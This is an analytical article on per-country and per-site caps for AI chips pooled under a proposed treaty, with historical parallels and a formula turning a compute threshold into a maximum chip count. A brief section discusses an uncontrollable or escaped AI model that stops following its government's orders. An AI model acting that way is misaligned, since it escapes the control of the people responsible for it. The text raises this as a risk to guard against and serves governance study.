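# Per-country and per-site caps on pooled AI chips

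## What pooling AI chips means and why a host state might seize them

Caps on pooled AI chips would limit how many chips any one country or data centre may hold under an international agreement that gathers them into monitored sites. The caps are meant to address the risk that a host government could seize a site, end the monitoring and train a dangerous AI model before other governments stop it. If the site held few enough chips, training would take long enough for other governments to intervene. The number can be calculated, but most of the inputs are uncertain.

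The most detailed plan for pooling is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. It contains a full treaty text with commentary, and several of the definitions below come from it.

### Chips, training and compute

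An AI chip is a processor designed to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once, because these make up most of an AI model's computation. The American company NVIDIA designs the great majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones. Other chips are usually compared with NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty puts the capacity of one H100 at three to ten times that of most consumer PC hardware.

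A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly runs data through the model, measures how far off the output is and adjusts the weights slightly. Developers usually train a large model on a broad mass of data first, then train it further for particular skills or behaviour, which they call post-training. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The same chips can do both training and inference, which creates a problem for pooling, because a country that keeps chips to run old models can also use them to make new ones.

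Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a three followed by 24 zeros. By 2025 about thirty models had passed 10^25 FLOP, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. Compute is only a rough proxy for how dangerous a model is. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, whereas inspectors can count operations.

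A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. Because chips differ, analysts add up their capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. The treaty text sets this at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (Memory also matters, but probably less than speed.) An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but a well-run training job might use only half of its chips' peak speed, so the two corrections roughly cancel and leave about 10^15 useful operations per second per chip. Scher and colleagues call these settings "realistic but optimistic". They assume efficient training, which makes them the cautious choice for anyone trying to prevent it. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents could do the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about three and a half days.

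### The MIRI draft agreement

The treaty would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the technical work, including tracking chips and checking how they are used. Other states would join as parties, and Scher and colleagues expect the influence of the two leading powers to bring in nearly all of them. Signatories would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and restrict research that makes training more efficient. No government has adopted such a treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for it did not exist.

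Article V, on consolidation, requires each government to ensure that every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory is in a facility that it has declared to the Technical Body and opened to inspection. Much of the hardware would stay where it is, because data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become monitored facilities once they have the necessary cameras and physical security. Clusters below 1,000 would move into larger sites. The treaty text gives governments 120 days for this, although the timetable in an appendix allows two years for finding the smallest clusters. After that, each government must update its register of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any, at home or abroad.

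Companies can keep ownership of their chips and continue using them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Owners whose clusters have been moved would use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the facilities, backed by tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs to check that the declarations were true. If these measures can't establish what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

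Below, "the pool" means all the AI chips that an agreement places in declared, monitored data centres, and a "host" is any country with some of those chips on its territory.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and found chip consolidation in only one, MIRI's. The rest rely on mixtures of inspection, licensing and controls built into the hardware.

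Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for wanting the chips in known buildings. The first is that nobody can yet monitor chips reliably from a distance. In principle, a chip could report its own location and workload, or refuse certain jobs. But Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that a chip proves its location with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Physical inspection needs no new technology and could begin at once. Scher and colleagues adopt a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and co-authors at the Center for a New American Security that mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and they add a year or two for retrofitting chips already in use. Writing in November 2025, they presented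 consolidation as the only feasible option for the time being, short of destroying the chips.

Their second reason is to deter breakout, an attempt by one party to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Other states can watch and disable a few known sites more easily than hundreds of scattered ones, and a government that expects its sites to be disabled has less reason to attempt a breakout.

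### No limit on any one country's share

None of the draft's fifteen articles limits how many chips one country or one site may hold. Governments may not spread their chips across so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the Technical Body can order them to consolidate further, which favors fewer, larger sites. Chip sales between parties carry a presumption of approval, so a rich country could lawfully accumulate a large share of the pool.

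Article VI lets the Executive Council limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The stated purpose is to stop parties from stockpiling chips that would shorten their path to superintelligence after leaving the treaty. The same worry motivates a per-country or per-site cap, but the Article VI power covers total production and does not limit where the chips end up.

The commentary on Article XV, which covers withdrawal, comes closest to addressing seizure by a host. Scher and colleagues list some stronger options there for parties who fear that another might leave, though they chose not to write them into the text. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that permanently disable the chips. New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Key infrastructure could also be placed in third countries, where others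 could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. This last option changes who the host is but doesn't remove the problem, because the third country could seize the chips itself.

### Why monitoring does not prevent a seizure

Here, "seizure" means that a host state takes physical control of the pooled chips on its territory and ends the monitoring. Cameras and inspectors make it hard to misuse the chips in secret, but they do very little to stop a government that no longer cares whether it is detected. Scher and colleagues write that their methods for catching covert violations "do not prevent overt violations", and for those the treaty relies on other states to respond.

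Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared facilities. They argue that a monitored site remains controllable even in the worst case, because its operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. That holds as long as the operator follows the agreement, but after a seizure the operator answers to the host, which then controls the power. Their paper sets aside both sovereignty and the response to a detected violation, the two issues that matter most here. Better chips might not close this gap either. The estimate of two to five years is for mechanisms that resist a state that tampers in secret and fears being caught. A host that seizes the chips is acting openly and can take the hardware apart in whatever time it has.

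A host government might seize the chips despite having signed the treaty. MIRI observes that states do not want to fall behind their rivals, and a host that suspects a secret project elsewhere may conclude that the treaty is failing anyway. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk of such a project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A host might also disbelieve the warnings and want the technology. Lawful withdrawal is unattractive to a government with such plans, because it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Some states have defied international agreements despite the consequences. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme under United Nations sanctions.

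Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their plan leaves too many chips in existence. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state seeking superintelligence might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others ample time to intervene. Scher and colleagues still keep the chips, because existing AI services are valuable and because they are optimistic that strong verification, with the political will to enforce it, would hold rogue states back. A cap is a compromise that keeps the chips but leaves no host with enough of them to build superintelligence before others can intervene. American plans for atomic energy in 1946 used a similar approach.

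### The sequence of a seizure

A seizure starts when the host's police or soldiers remove the inspectors and disconnect the cameras. Other governments would probably know within hours, since the loss of the signal would alert them.

The host then has to make the chips usable for training, and how much work that takes depends on what the monitors did to them. Under the draft, the monitors may have throttled the connections between chips so that the machines can run a model but not train one efficiently. They may also have installed devices that can disable chips remotely, or had some of the hardware switched off. The host's engineers must undo these measures, reconnect the machines, and bring in training code and data, and they may never get some of the chips back into service.

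Once enough of the seized chips work, the host state begins training, either from scratch or from an existing model whose weights are stored on the site. It can add any chips it had hidden or that the agreement exempted. The total number of completed operations rises with every hour of training.

Meanwhile, the other states can use the treaty's ordinary dispute procedure, which gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but that procedure suits an ambiguous case better than a seizure. In an emergency, any party may go directly to the draft's "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. If the host is the United States or China, it can block any Executive Council decision, and the others would have to act without one.

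The outcome turns on whether the host completes a dangerous training run before that response takes effect, and six quantities decide it:

- The danger threshold (F) is the training compute, in FLOP, at which a model is assumed to become dangerous. Nobody knows the true figure.
- The deadline (T) is the computing time that the host has before others stop it.
- The useful rate (r) is the number of operations per second that each H100-equivalent contributes to training, here 10^15.
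- The usable share (φ) is the fraction of the seized capacity that the host can put to work before the deadline.
- Chips outside the pool (h) are the H100-equivalents that the host holds undeclared or under an exemption and could add to what it seizes.
- The efficiency factor (g) is how many times less compute a given capability needs after one year of progress in algorithms. With a factor of 3, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train this year would take 3 × 10^24 next year.

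The cap (c) is the largest number of H100-equivalents that a country or site may hold without the host reaching the threshold. The analysis covers one host acting alone.

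## Equal shares or shares too small to use

A cap on pooled chips can ensure either that a state which seizes its chips gets no further than its rivals could, or that the seized chips are too few to train a dangerous model at all. People might describe either result by saying that no single seizure is decisive, but the two lead to different caps.

Under the parity standard, a seizure must not put the seizing state ahead of other states. Its rivals must be able to use the chips on their territory to match whatever it can do with the chips on its own. This depends on how the pool is divided, not on its size. If the largest host has a share *s* of the pool, all the others together have (1 − *s*)/*s* times as much, which is the same amount when *s* is a half and twice as much when *s* is a third.

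Under the insufficiency standard, the chips one state can seize must be too few to produce the danger. The operations the host completes before the deadline (T), using the seized chips and any it held outside the pool, must stay below the danger threshold (F). The standard does not depend on how many chips other countries have.

Suppose three countries each hold a million H100-equivalents. This satisfies parity, but any of them could do the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about 50 minutes once its chips were working. If all three doubled their holdings, parity would still hold and the time would fall to 25 minutes. Suppose instead that one country holds 1,000 and no other country has more than 100. This fails parity, but the same computation would take the leading country about 35 days, which might be long enough for others to stop it.

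### The strategic balance of 1946

The parity standard comes from the first plans to control atomic energy. In March 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Governments and companies could keep the safer activities, under licence. Five consultants to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson wrote the report, and their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The Atomic Development Authority's plants had to stand on some country's territory, and pooled chips raise the same difficulty.

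The consultants did not think the Authority could defend a plant against the country around it. A United Nations guard might be desirable, but it could be "little more than a token". They saw the real protection in other nations having similar plants and stockpiles within their own borders, so that a seizure need not leave those nations at a disadvantage. They wanted the Authority's charter to include a plan for where to place its property to maintain a "strategic balance" among nations, and expected this to help even if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed. The dangerous plants would be allocated among countries on security grounds, and each host country could then choose the site and use the electricity.

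They also argued that a country with plants on its own soil would have less reason to rely on trusting the United States or to start a secret programme. In 1946, with the main American atomic sites at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, other nations had to choose between the two.

In addition to distributing the material, the consultants wanted to keep stockpiles as small as sensible engineering and economics allowed. As far as practicable, the Authority would "denature" its material by contaminating it so that it could still fuel a reactor but could not readily be made into a bomb. The consultants estimated that after a seizure, a state would need "a year or more" to produce enough weapons to have an important influence on a war, and the seizure itself would be an unmistakable warning.

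These measures go some way towards making shares too small to use, but stop well short of it. The consultants set no ceiling on what a site could hold, and they expected the seizing state to get its weapons eventually. The year was meant to give other nations time to prepare their defences. Their criteria for a good plan, set out earlier in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, also combine time and rank. One is that danger signals must come early enough for others to act. Another is that if the plan fails, a nation such as the United States must still be relatively secure "compared to any other nation".

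Denaturing proved to be the weak part. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, recounts that Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, already thought the public overestimated it. Wu adds that 25 years later nobody had demonstrated it in practice. The equal distribution of plants did not depend on denaturing working, but the difficulty of using a seized stockpile partly did. A cap on chips carries a similar risk if it relies on throttled connections or remote off-switches to keep seized hardware out of use.

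The balance would also come only at the end. Barnard and colleagues planned to bring raw materials under control first and to build plants in other countries over several years. The American plants would stay where they were during the transition, and the consultants reassured readers that a breakdown would leave the United States "in a favorable position". An AI agreement would start from a similar imbalance, since the United States has by far the largest share of the chips.

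### Quotas at the United Nations

The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission took up the question in three reports between December 1946 and May 1948. In the first, it listed accounting, inspection, supervision, management and licensing as ways to reduce the danger of seizure. The Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) has an entry for the geographical dispersal of stocks and plants in the first report, but nearly all its references to quotas are to the second report, from September 1947. Those quotas concerned the mining of ore and the production of nuclear fuel.

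According to Wu's description of the second report, the treaty itself would contain principles for distributing plants and weapons-usable stockpiles. No location would have a larger share than any other, which was supposed to prevent both military capability and military superiority. Equal shares can prevent superiority, but an equal share of a large stockpile is still a military capability. The Commission's more specific proposal was closer to plain parity, calling for a distribution that would "minimize the possibility that seizure could provide an aggressor with a military advantage".

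The Commission did not trust the new agency to set the shares, because the shares affected world security. Governments would have to agree on them in advance, and the governments never did. In a United Nations committee debate, one speaker listed the location of plants and the distribution of quotas among the very important questions still unresolved.

The Soviet Union's main objections concerned sovereignty and American control. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), the record of a session that June, Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko rejected international ownership, management and licensing of atomic plants as incompatible with national sovereignty. He expected the agency to become a tool of American industrialists and financiers, and said his government would not place any branch of its economy under foreign control. He wanted a convention that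 banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy existing ones within three months. Inspection would then enforce the ban. He also complained that the American approach would put other countries' raw materials under control while leaving the United States free to act. This reading was not unreasonable, since the plan kept the American plants in place during the transition.

Andrei Vyshinsky, another Soviet delegate, told the United Nations that quotas for raw materials and atomic fuel could offer a way out of the deadlock. But the *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), a Soviet document from November of that year marked "approved", allowed delegates only to explore the idea and told them not to accept quotas before a ban on the bomb. The directive argued that a limit on future production would do nothing about the bombs the United States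 already had, and that the international body needed to check compliance would certainly be turned against the Soviet Union.

The Soviet position contained propaganda, but its point about existing bombs is a good one and applies to AI. Two states with equal numbers of chips are not equal if one begins with much better models. After a seizure, that state could train further from the weights it already has, while its rival might have to start from scratch. A parity rule for AI would therefore have to account for models and expertise as well as hardware, and expertise is very hard to share out by treaty.

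### The one-third limit in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, extended parity to conventional weapons. It set equal ceilings for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact between the Atlantic and the Urals, to stop either side from massing forces for a sudden offensive. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 heavy artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

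Each alliance divided its allowance among its members, but no single state could have more than about a third of the combined total. Arms-control specialists call this the sufficiency rule, which has little to do with the insufficiency standard. For tanks, the limit was about 13,300 out of 40,000. The rule mattered most for the Soviet Union, which had the largest forces. At the limit, the Soviet Union could still own two thirds of its alliance's allowance, but all the other states together would have twice as many tanks as it did.

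A one-third rule prevents a state from dominating all the others combined, but it doesn't limit absolute numbers. An army with 13,300 tanks can do enormous damage, and the rule would permit 40,000 if the total were 120,000. In Europe, the ceilings on the two alliances set that limit, and the parties removed more than 52,000 pieces of equipment between 1992 and 2008. A one-third share of the chip pool has the same defect. Without a limit on the whole pool, a host could stay within its third every year while the time it needed for a dangerous training run kept shrinking.

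The treaty also shows how heavily parity depends on alliances. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and several of its members later joined NATO. The Arms Control Association puts the combined limit for NATO's members in the treaty at 101,697 pieces of equipment as of January 2007, against 28,216 for Russia. The same could happen with chips. If three hosts each hold a third of the pool and two of them are allies, the remaining host faces twice its own capacity.

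A 1999 revision of the treaty replaced the alliance limits with national ones and added "territorial ceilings", which covered all the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery inside a country's borders, including those of foreign forces. Only four of the thirty states ratified it, so it never took effect. A cap on pooled chips still needs to count by location rather than ownership, because a host country can seize a foreign company's chips as easily as a domestic company's.

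### If the danger is one state's advantage

There is a good case for equal shares if governments can control the AI they build and the fear is that one of them will use it to dominate the rest, for example through cyberattacks or new weapons. Rivals with equal hardware could train a comparable model and run about as many copies of it. A government that expects this has less to gain from seizing chips. The consultants' 1946 argument about secret programmes would also apply.

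Parity is also much easier to calculate. Inspectors can count chips, and nobody has to know the danger threshold or how quickly other states would intervene. If someone discovers a training method that needs a third of the compute, the ratios between countries stay the same as long as everyone learns the method.

But under equal shares, rivals can respond to one host's breach only if they can use their own chips. Those chips would also be in monitored facilities, perhaps with throttled connections, and the rivals would have to leave the agreement to train on them. They would all be responding to one breach by breaking the agreement themselves, which works badly if some lack engineers or hesitate because they still want the agreement to survive.

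Equal shares also leave the seizing state with a head start. With equal chips and equal skill, a state that starts training ten days later also finishes ten days later. Smaller equal shares don't reduce that lead, although they lengthen both training runs, which leaves more time for sabotage or negotiation. The consultants of 1946 could tolerate a delay because a seizing state needed a year or more to accumulate a useful number of bombs. But a trained model can be copied quickly, and it may help its owners build a better one. Ten days might be a serious advantage if AI can greatly speed up AI research, but parity looks considerably safer if progress after the first dangerous model is slow or other limits apply.

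### If the danger is the model itself

Equal shares do not protect against somebody training a model that nobody can control, because other countries' chips would not undo the result. A nuclear arsenal can deter a rival government from using its own weapons because that government controls them and wants to survive. But deterring a government does not stop a model that no longer follows its orders.

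Matching the seizing state would probably make things worse, because more states would be attempting the same dangerous project. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of producing an uncontrollable model, three attempts would have a 27% chance of producing at least one. The 10% is only for illustration, but the total risk grows with the number of attempts whatever the risk of each one.

Rivals with equally capable AI might contain an escaped model, as a defender of parity could argue, but an agreement that bans dangerous training also stops them from having such AI ready. They would need to train it in a hurry after the seizure, without knowing how to control it. If they did know, the seizing state might know too, and the main danger would again be how that state chose to use its model.

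Because the MIRI draft would halt work on superintelligence in every country, a cap added to it would have to meet the insufficiency standard. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal similarly limited uranium enrichment to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce material for a bomb.

An insufficiency cap requires less of other states in one respect. They must stop the host before the deadline, but they need no chips or AI projects of their own to do it. However, someone must estimate the threshold and the deadline, and an optimistic error in either makes the cap too high without anyone noticing. Better algorithms lower the threshold over time, so a cap that was adequate when governments signed can become too high. Hidden chips also weaken the cap. If the pool is large, a low cap means many host countries, each of which could try to seize the chips on its territory.

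A host kept below the danger threshold could still train a model good enough to give it some advantage, so governments worried about domination might want both standards. They could meet both by setting the same limit on the number of chips at every host, provided the limit is low enough to satisfy insufficiency and at least three hosts are at the limit. No host could then have more than a third of the pool, as the European rule requires. A one-third rule alone would not satisfy insufficiency because it doesn't limit the number of chips.

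## From a compute threshold to a maximum number of chips

An insufficiency cap starts from a danger threshold in FLOP, but inspectors count hardware. To convert one into the other, suppose a host seizes *N* H100-equivalents, each contributing *r* useful operations to training every second. After *t* seconds the host has completed *N* × *r* × *t* operations. The cap is the value of *N* at which this total reaches the threshold exactly when the deadline runs out. Setting *N* × *r* × *T* equal to *F* and dividing both sides by *r* × *T* gives

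c = F / (r × T)

F is in FLOP, r is in FLOP per second per H100-equivalent, and T is in seconds, so the result is a number of H100-equivalents. A host with exactly that many would reach the threshold at the end of T, so the actual cap would have to be somewhat lower. The formula also assumes that the host can use every seized chip for all of T and has no other chips. The cap could be higher if only some of the seized chips were usable, but it would have to be lower if the host had chips outside the pool.

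The same multiplication is a standard way to estimate the compute used to train a finished model. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls it the hardware-based method. The alternative, a parameter-based method, starts from the model's size and the amount of training data.

### Precision and utilisation

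A chip's useful rate is its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation, the fraction of the peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Peak speed depends on precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. The chip can process more numbers per second when it uses fewer bits, but the rounding errors are larger.

NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists a peak of 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in specially arranged data. Without sparsity, the peak is 1,979 trillion. Chips average less than their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory, for results from other chips or for a restart after a fault. The conventional rate of 10^15 operations per second assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, meaning the chip averages half its peak without sparsity.

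The MIRI draft's figures give the same rate. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at these settings would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. 7.3 days is about 631,000 seconds, so 16 chips supply 10.1 million chip-seconds. Dividing 10^22 by that gives 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, and the two-year figure gives the same result. Rounding up to 10^15 changes the caps by about 1%. Under the draft, an 8-bit operation counts as a full operation towards the training limits, so F and r are in the same unit.

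### The draft's limit of 16 chips

The draft's limit on unmonitored clusters comes from this formula, with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a deadline of two years. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that would let people with undeclared chips reach 10^22 FLOP, above which training needs approval and monitoring, but make reaching the prohibited 10^24 FLOP impractically slow. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and very few individuals own 16 H100s.

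A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They still accept that the limit might have to fall to 8, which would double the training times.

Sixteen chips are a bigger problem if their owner starts from an existing model. The draft bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP for models that predate the agreement, but sixteen chips, the most an unmonitored cluster can have, could exceed that limit in about ten weeks.

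### Measured rates in 2025 and 2026

Real training runs rarely achieve 50% of the 8-bit peak on H100s. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary*, a set of benchmarks for its own training software, lists 822 trillion operations per second per chip, or 42% of the peak, for 1,024 H100s training Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters (weights) on every token (a word or part of a word).

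Many recent models are instead "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. These models need less arithmetic but keep the chips less busy. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary Archive* gives 338 trillion operations per second per H100 for DeepSeek-V3 and about 240 trillion for Qwen3 235B, another Chinese model.

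Benchmarks also leave out the breakdowns that happen during a long training run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes one such run in detail. Reflection trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, for 21.9 days on 6,144 of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the parameter-based method gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

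The hardware-based method gives a similar total. Reflection puts the GB300's 16-bit peak at 2,250 trillion operations per second. The chips averaged 18% of that peak while the job was running, and 77% of the elapsed time went into work that survived in the final model. Multiplying everything together gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Reflection's cluster was equal to about 14,000 H100s in peak 16-bit performance. If each H100-equivalent had performed 10^15 useful operations per second, the run would have finished in under three days. It took 21.9 days, so the actual average was about 0.13 × 10^15 operations per second per H100-equivalent, an eighth of the assumed rate.

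Some of that loss was avoidable. The job had to restart 103 times after interruptions, typically losing about an hour each time. After Reflection installed a batch of fixes, the productive share of the time rose to 92% for the last fifth of the run. Beam also trained mainly at 16 bits, so a state using 8 bits could train faster on the same hardware.

Beam's utilisation was not unusually low. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, assumes that pre-training, the first stage of training, achieves 15–35% of the chips' 16-bit peak. It assumes only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, because the model must generate attempts before it can learn from them. During Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection used about four to five chips to generate attempts for every chip that updated the model.

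Utilisation figures are comparable only if they count the same work. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips with a utilisation of 33% if calculations repeated to save memory are counted, and 26% if they are not. A threshold estimated from model size and data excludes these repeated calculations, so the utilisation figure used with it should exclude them too.

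Newer chips can exceed 10^15 useful operations per second per H100-equivalent. In NVIDIA's benchmarks, the GB300 trains Llama 3.1 405B at 2,646 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 3,575 trillion with 4-bit numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion for this chip, slightly higher than the peak Reflection uses. By that figure, one GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s, and the useful rates per H100-equivalent are about 1.05 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers.

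Four-bit training is less established, and low precision can make training unstable. In *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI expected 8-bit training to become standard only around 2028, with 4-bit perhaps following. Software improvements also speed up training on hardware that a host already has. NVIDIA reports that they made DeepSeek-V3 training 1.5 times as fast on the same GB300 system within six months.

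Measured speeds therefore range from about 0.13 × 10^15 for a complete run, including interruptions, to 1.4 × 10^15 for a benchmark under favourable conditions. A cap should use a figure near the top of this range, because underestimating the host's speed makes the cap too high. The conventional 10^15 still looks reasonable, but it is no longer a safe upper limit.

### Caps for three deadlines

At 10^15 operations per second, one H100-equivalent completes about 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). If the danger threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the cap is 10^26 divided by 7.776 × 10^21, or about 12,900 H100-equivalents. With a 30-day deadline, each chip does a third as much and the cap rises to about 38,600. With a 7-day deadline, it is about 165,000.

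The table repeats the calculation for four thresholds, starting with the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The formula doesn't determine which threshold or deadline is right.

| Danger threshold (F) | Cap if T = 90 days | Cap if T = 30 days | Cap if T = 7 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^24 FLOP | 129 | 386 | 1,650 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,290 | 3,860 | 16,500 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,900 | 38,600 | 165,000 |
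| 10^27 FLOP | 129,000 | 386,000 | 1,650,000 |

*Maximum H100-equivalents per host. Author's own arithmetic from c = F / (r × T), with r = 10^15 FLOP per second, rounded to three significant figures.*

The largest cap in the table is almost 13,000 times the smallest. A single rack of 72 GB300s, at about 180 H100-equivalents, would exceed the smallest cap.

### Which errors matter most

The cap is proportional to the threshold F and inversely proportional to the deadline T and the useful rate r. A factor-of-two error in any of the three therefore changes the cap by a factor of two, but some of them could be much further off than others.

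Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so an H100 training at 8 bits can contribute at most about twice the assumed rate. In that case, the cap should have been about 6,400 chips instead of 12,900. The error in the estimated threshold has no such limit and could easily be a factor of ten. If governments set the cap for 10^26 FLOP and the true threshold is 10^25, a host at the cap reaches it in 9 days instead of 90. A modest error in the deadline matters less. If other states need 120 days to stop the host instead of 90, the cap should have been a quarter lower, at about 9,600.

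These errors multiply. Suppose the threshold is ten times too high, the response takes 120 days and the host trains 40% faster than assumed. The correct cap is then about 690 H100-equivalents, not 12,900.

A cautious assumption about the useful rate also lowers the cap on each host. If every host were as slow as Reflection was with Beam, each could hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents instead of the 12,900 in the table, and the pool would need far fewer hosts. But governments would then be relying on a state that seized the chips to be no better at training than Reflection was on its first open model.

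### Why caps must count performance

A cap on the number of chips would weaken with each new generation of hardware. NVIDIA's Rubin chip, which was on sale in 2026, has a peak of 17,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits without sparsity, about 8.8 times the H100's. If a treaty allowed 12,900 chips of any kind, a host could fill its quota with Rubins and reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten days, compared with 90 days for H100s, again assuming 50% utilisation.

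Counting in H100-equivalents avoids this only if the conversion is right. The MIRI draft defines the unit by its 16-bit speed or by a "Total Processing Performance" of 15,824. Total Processing Performance is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. For an H100, the two definitions agree at both 16 and 8 bits, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

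The two definitions give different results for a Rubin, which devotes much more of its capacity to low-precision arithmetic. Its 16-bit peak is 4,000 trillion operations per second, equivalent to about 4 H100s. Its 8-bit peak gives a Total Processing Performance of 140,000, equivalent to 8.8 H100s. Under the 16-bit definition, a host with a cap of 12,900 H100-equivalents could hold about 3,200 Rubins. Training at 8 bits and 50% utilisation, those chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 41 days, less than half the intended time.

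Whether H100-equivalents are measured by 16-bit or 8-bit performance could decide whether a real site is legal. NVIDIA is working with a company called Noetra on a national AI facility in Japan with 27,500 Rubins. That is about 111,000 H100-equivalents by the 16-bit definition, which is within the 129,000 cap for 10^27 FLOP and 90 days, but about 243,000 by the 8-bit figure, nearly twice the cap.

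The safer rule is to convert each chip using its peak speed at whichever training precision gives the highest number. This will sometimes overstate what a chip can do. The GB300, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B only 35% faster at 4 bits than at 8. Measured training speed would be more accurate, but it changes whenever the software improves, whereas a chip's peak speed is fixed and inspectors can look it up.

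### Limits from memory and connections

Chips can have enough arithmetic speed for a training run but too little memory to do it efficiently. During training, the hardware must store the model's weights and other data used to adjust them. For Beam, which has 501 billion parameters in total, a complete saved copy of this data took up 7.7 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding that much would take 97 H100s, before counting the memory needed for calculations. Engineers can move some of the data to a server's ordinary memory, but this slows training.

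Memory is therefore a constraint in the lowest rows of the table. A host with 129 H100s would have about 10 terabytes, just enough for Beam's training state. If the same cap were converted at 8 bits, the host could have 14 Rubins, with only about 4 terabytes in total, because memory has grown more slowly than speed. 12,900 H100s would have over 1,000 terabytes, so speed is more likely to be the limit.

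The MIRI draft applies its monitoring rules to any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder to split a secret training run across many small clusters. Chips in separate machines count as one cluster if they share a building, work on a job together or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second.

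Connections between chips matter most for mixture-of-experts models. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's data must travel to the right chips and back at every expert layer. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, estimates that this traffic can take up to 60% of the training time for a model like DeepSeek-V3 unless engineers optimise it. Bandwidth drops about tenfold when data leaves the fast links inside a server or rack for the wider network. Beyond some point, adding chips no longer makes training faster.

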